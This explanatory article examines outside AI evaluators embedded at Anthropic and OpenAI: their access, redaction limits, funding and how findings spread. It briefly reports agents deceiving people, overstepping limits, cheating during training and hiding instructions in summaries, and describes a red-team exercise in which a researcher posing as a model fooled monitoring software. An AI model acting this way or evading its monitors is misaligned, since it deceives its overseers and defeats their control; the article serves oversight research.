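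Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights, under a three-tier system. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

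These tiers describe what Anthropic grants an evaluator, not how far the public can rely on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes a scale for that reliability. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" run from time-limited audits to continuous checking that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's work inside Anthropic is a step towards continuous checking, but to withstand deception, METR would probably need its own way to confirm that the records it sees are complete.

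### Four narrower pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table summarises their tasks, using Transluce's announcement and the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; only staff and models that OpenAI selects |
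| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is still open |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

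These pilots could let outsiders answer questions about training that they have so far had to trust developers to answer. METR can sample copies of the model saved during the run, records of its attempts at tasks, and OpenAI's records of misbehaviour, so it could check whether cheating increased during training, as OpenAI found in the runs behind its research model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a related question for its team of six, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls.

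METR had proposed a much broader survey that would include internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example. OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is smaller. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Their work therefore leaves out the organisational failures behind the July breach. METR's remit at Anthropic does include company practices.

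Organisational failures are also hard to find without talking freely to employees. Apollo can propose people to interview, but OpenAI decides whom it interviews. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Suppose an engineer says that a manager ignored an alert. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

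Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face inquiry, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make other employees more guarded with evaluators.

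OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it has agreed with Apollo not to redact anything simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also request delays to publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay keeps attackers from learning about a flaw before it is fixed, but it also leaves any other developer with the same flaw exposed unless someone warns that developer privately.

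The restriction on internal-only models could keep more findings from the public. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will test at least one such model but can't publish results about it. If Transluce had tested the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack under these terms, it could not have told the public what it found. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's overseers could learn of a problem that other developers never hear about.

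### What private evidence added

Even one unpublished document can change an evaluator's view. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The three METR researchers began the review before the October agreement and worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October 20 review but did neither.

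Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance will weaken as models improve. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A competitor planning to copy that monitoring knows to be careful, but it can't tell which weakness to avoid without the examples.

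Hands-on testing can produce a more specific lesson. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This supports the rule Anthropic later set for its outside testers, that a monitor should follow a model's reasoning as well as its actions, although following the reasoning helps only while models still reason in readable text.

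METR's inquiry at OpenAI after the July breach was much shorter. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the three investigators first had two days on site, and that two more invitations brought the total to six. More time would have helped with the volume of records, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, also admitted that he lacked good methods for understanding what many agents are doing together.

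Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on the most extensive study so far, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but added that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

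For that study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in the October terms. It removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR, arguing that they could help competitors speed up their own research. Other developers therefore know to look for a similar acceleration, but can't compare their figures with Anthropic's. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and secrecy will be hard to negotiate because evidence about this danger can itself help a company move faster.

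### Carrying lessons from one developer to another

An evaluator that has worked at several developers can recognise a pattern that each company might think is unique to itself. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR gave each company a private report and published a joint report containing the details the companies had approved. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the tasks or appear to complete them.

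METR published this finding in May, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It described the habit that would drive OpenAI's agents, but it gave OpenAI's engineers no specific reason to inspect the shared software service. Companies can easily share a general lesson because it reveals little about them, but the details an engineer would need to act on it are the ones they most want to protect.

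Evaluators can sometimes avoid this problem by bringing a test to the next company instead of revealing what they found at the last one. Suppose METR learns at one company that a model hides instructions in its progress summaries. It can then check for hidden instructions in progress summaries at the next company without saying where the idea came from. A strict confidentiality agreement might still forbid this if the idea came from private records.

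Telling the second company directly would usually break the rules. A contract seen by Reuters can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic is closed off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, so METR's staff at OpenAI would presumably have to wait for the team's public report. Reuters also reports discussions about barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. A ban would protect trade secrets but remove the people best placed to notice that two developers have the same fault.

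Companies could agree in advance on an exception for shared infrastructure. An evaluator that found a dangerous software package or a contractor's open internet connection could then warn every known user after giving the first company a few days to respond. This exception would have covered the fault at Irregular.

### A few evaluators for several developers

METR has staff at Anthropic, an agreement with OpenAI and recent experience with internal models at Google and Meta. Similar reports from METR on all four companies would share any blind spot in its methods, so they would not be independent confirmation.

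Nobody yet knows how well outside evaluators' methods work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game the tests. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can challenge an evaluator's judgement, which they can't do when the evidence is redacted.

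There are also very few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In its own search for incidents, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If six evaluators each read one a minute for eight hours every working day, they would need almost 13 years. They have to take samples or give much of the reading to AI agents. They can still be useful without reading everything, since the October review needed only one document.

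An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March and used the key to run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, and it has since invested more in security.

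All these evaluators work by invitation, so one that embarrasses the company risks a smaller role next time. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get any further access they request. The October review of Anthropic was blunt even though the company held a veto, so evaluators who depend on a company can still criticize it. But readers can't tell what criticism an evaluator chose to leave out.

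### Funding, standards and protection for outside researchers

Evaluators also depend on the company that pays them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for evaluators while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. If a common fund chose the evaluators, a company could not drop one that had criticised it.

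Independent funding would not be enough, however. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and other on-site costs, but it still needs the company's permission to examine anything. Evaluators paid from a public fund would also need a legal right of access, which Amodei's proposal for mandatory evaluators might provide.

Accreditation could help with other weaknesses. An accrediting body could check evaluators' expertise, conflicts of interest and security before a developer gave them access. But it could not certify that their tests detect misalignment until researchers agree on how to do that, and expensive requirements might leave even fewer organisations able to compete.

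Evaluators can disclose their working conditions without waiting for an accrediting body. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and will list the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication. Disclosure lets readers see when an evaluator found no problem because the company had not let it look, though it doesn't itself give evaluators more access.

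For researchers who are not invited in, Longpre and colleagues recommended standard reports for AI flaws, company disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system to send each report to everyone the flaw may affect (*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, 2025). The shared system would fill the gap they documented a year later in their survey of reporting systems.

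This would also do more to reduce concentration than adding a fifth evaluator at OpenAI, because anyone could take part without the company choosing them. But outsiders can test only what they can access, so they could not have found the message board that OpenAI's agents built during training.

### Developers outside these arrangements

The October and November agreements cover only Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined them in signing a White House accord on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators. A company could presumably keep that pledge without giving evaluators desks or employee-like access. Google and Meta took part in METR's joint exercise, but xAI did not.

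DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral are not among the six signatories or the four participants in that exercise. Their engineers can learn from the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI only what those two companies allow into public reports. If a public report leaves out the cause of a failure, the company that hosted the evaluators can still read the full version and fix the problem, but other developers have to find the cause themselves.
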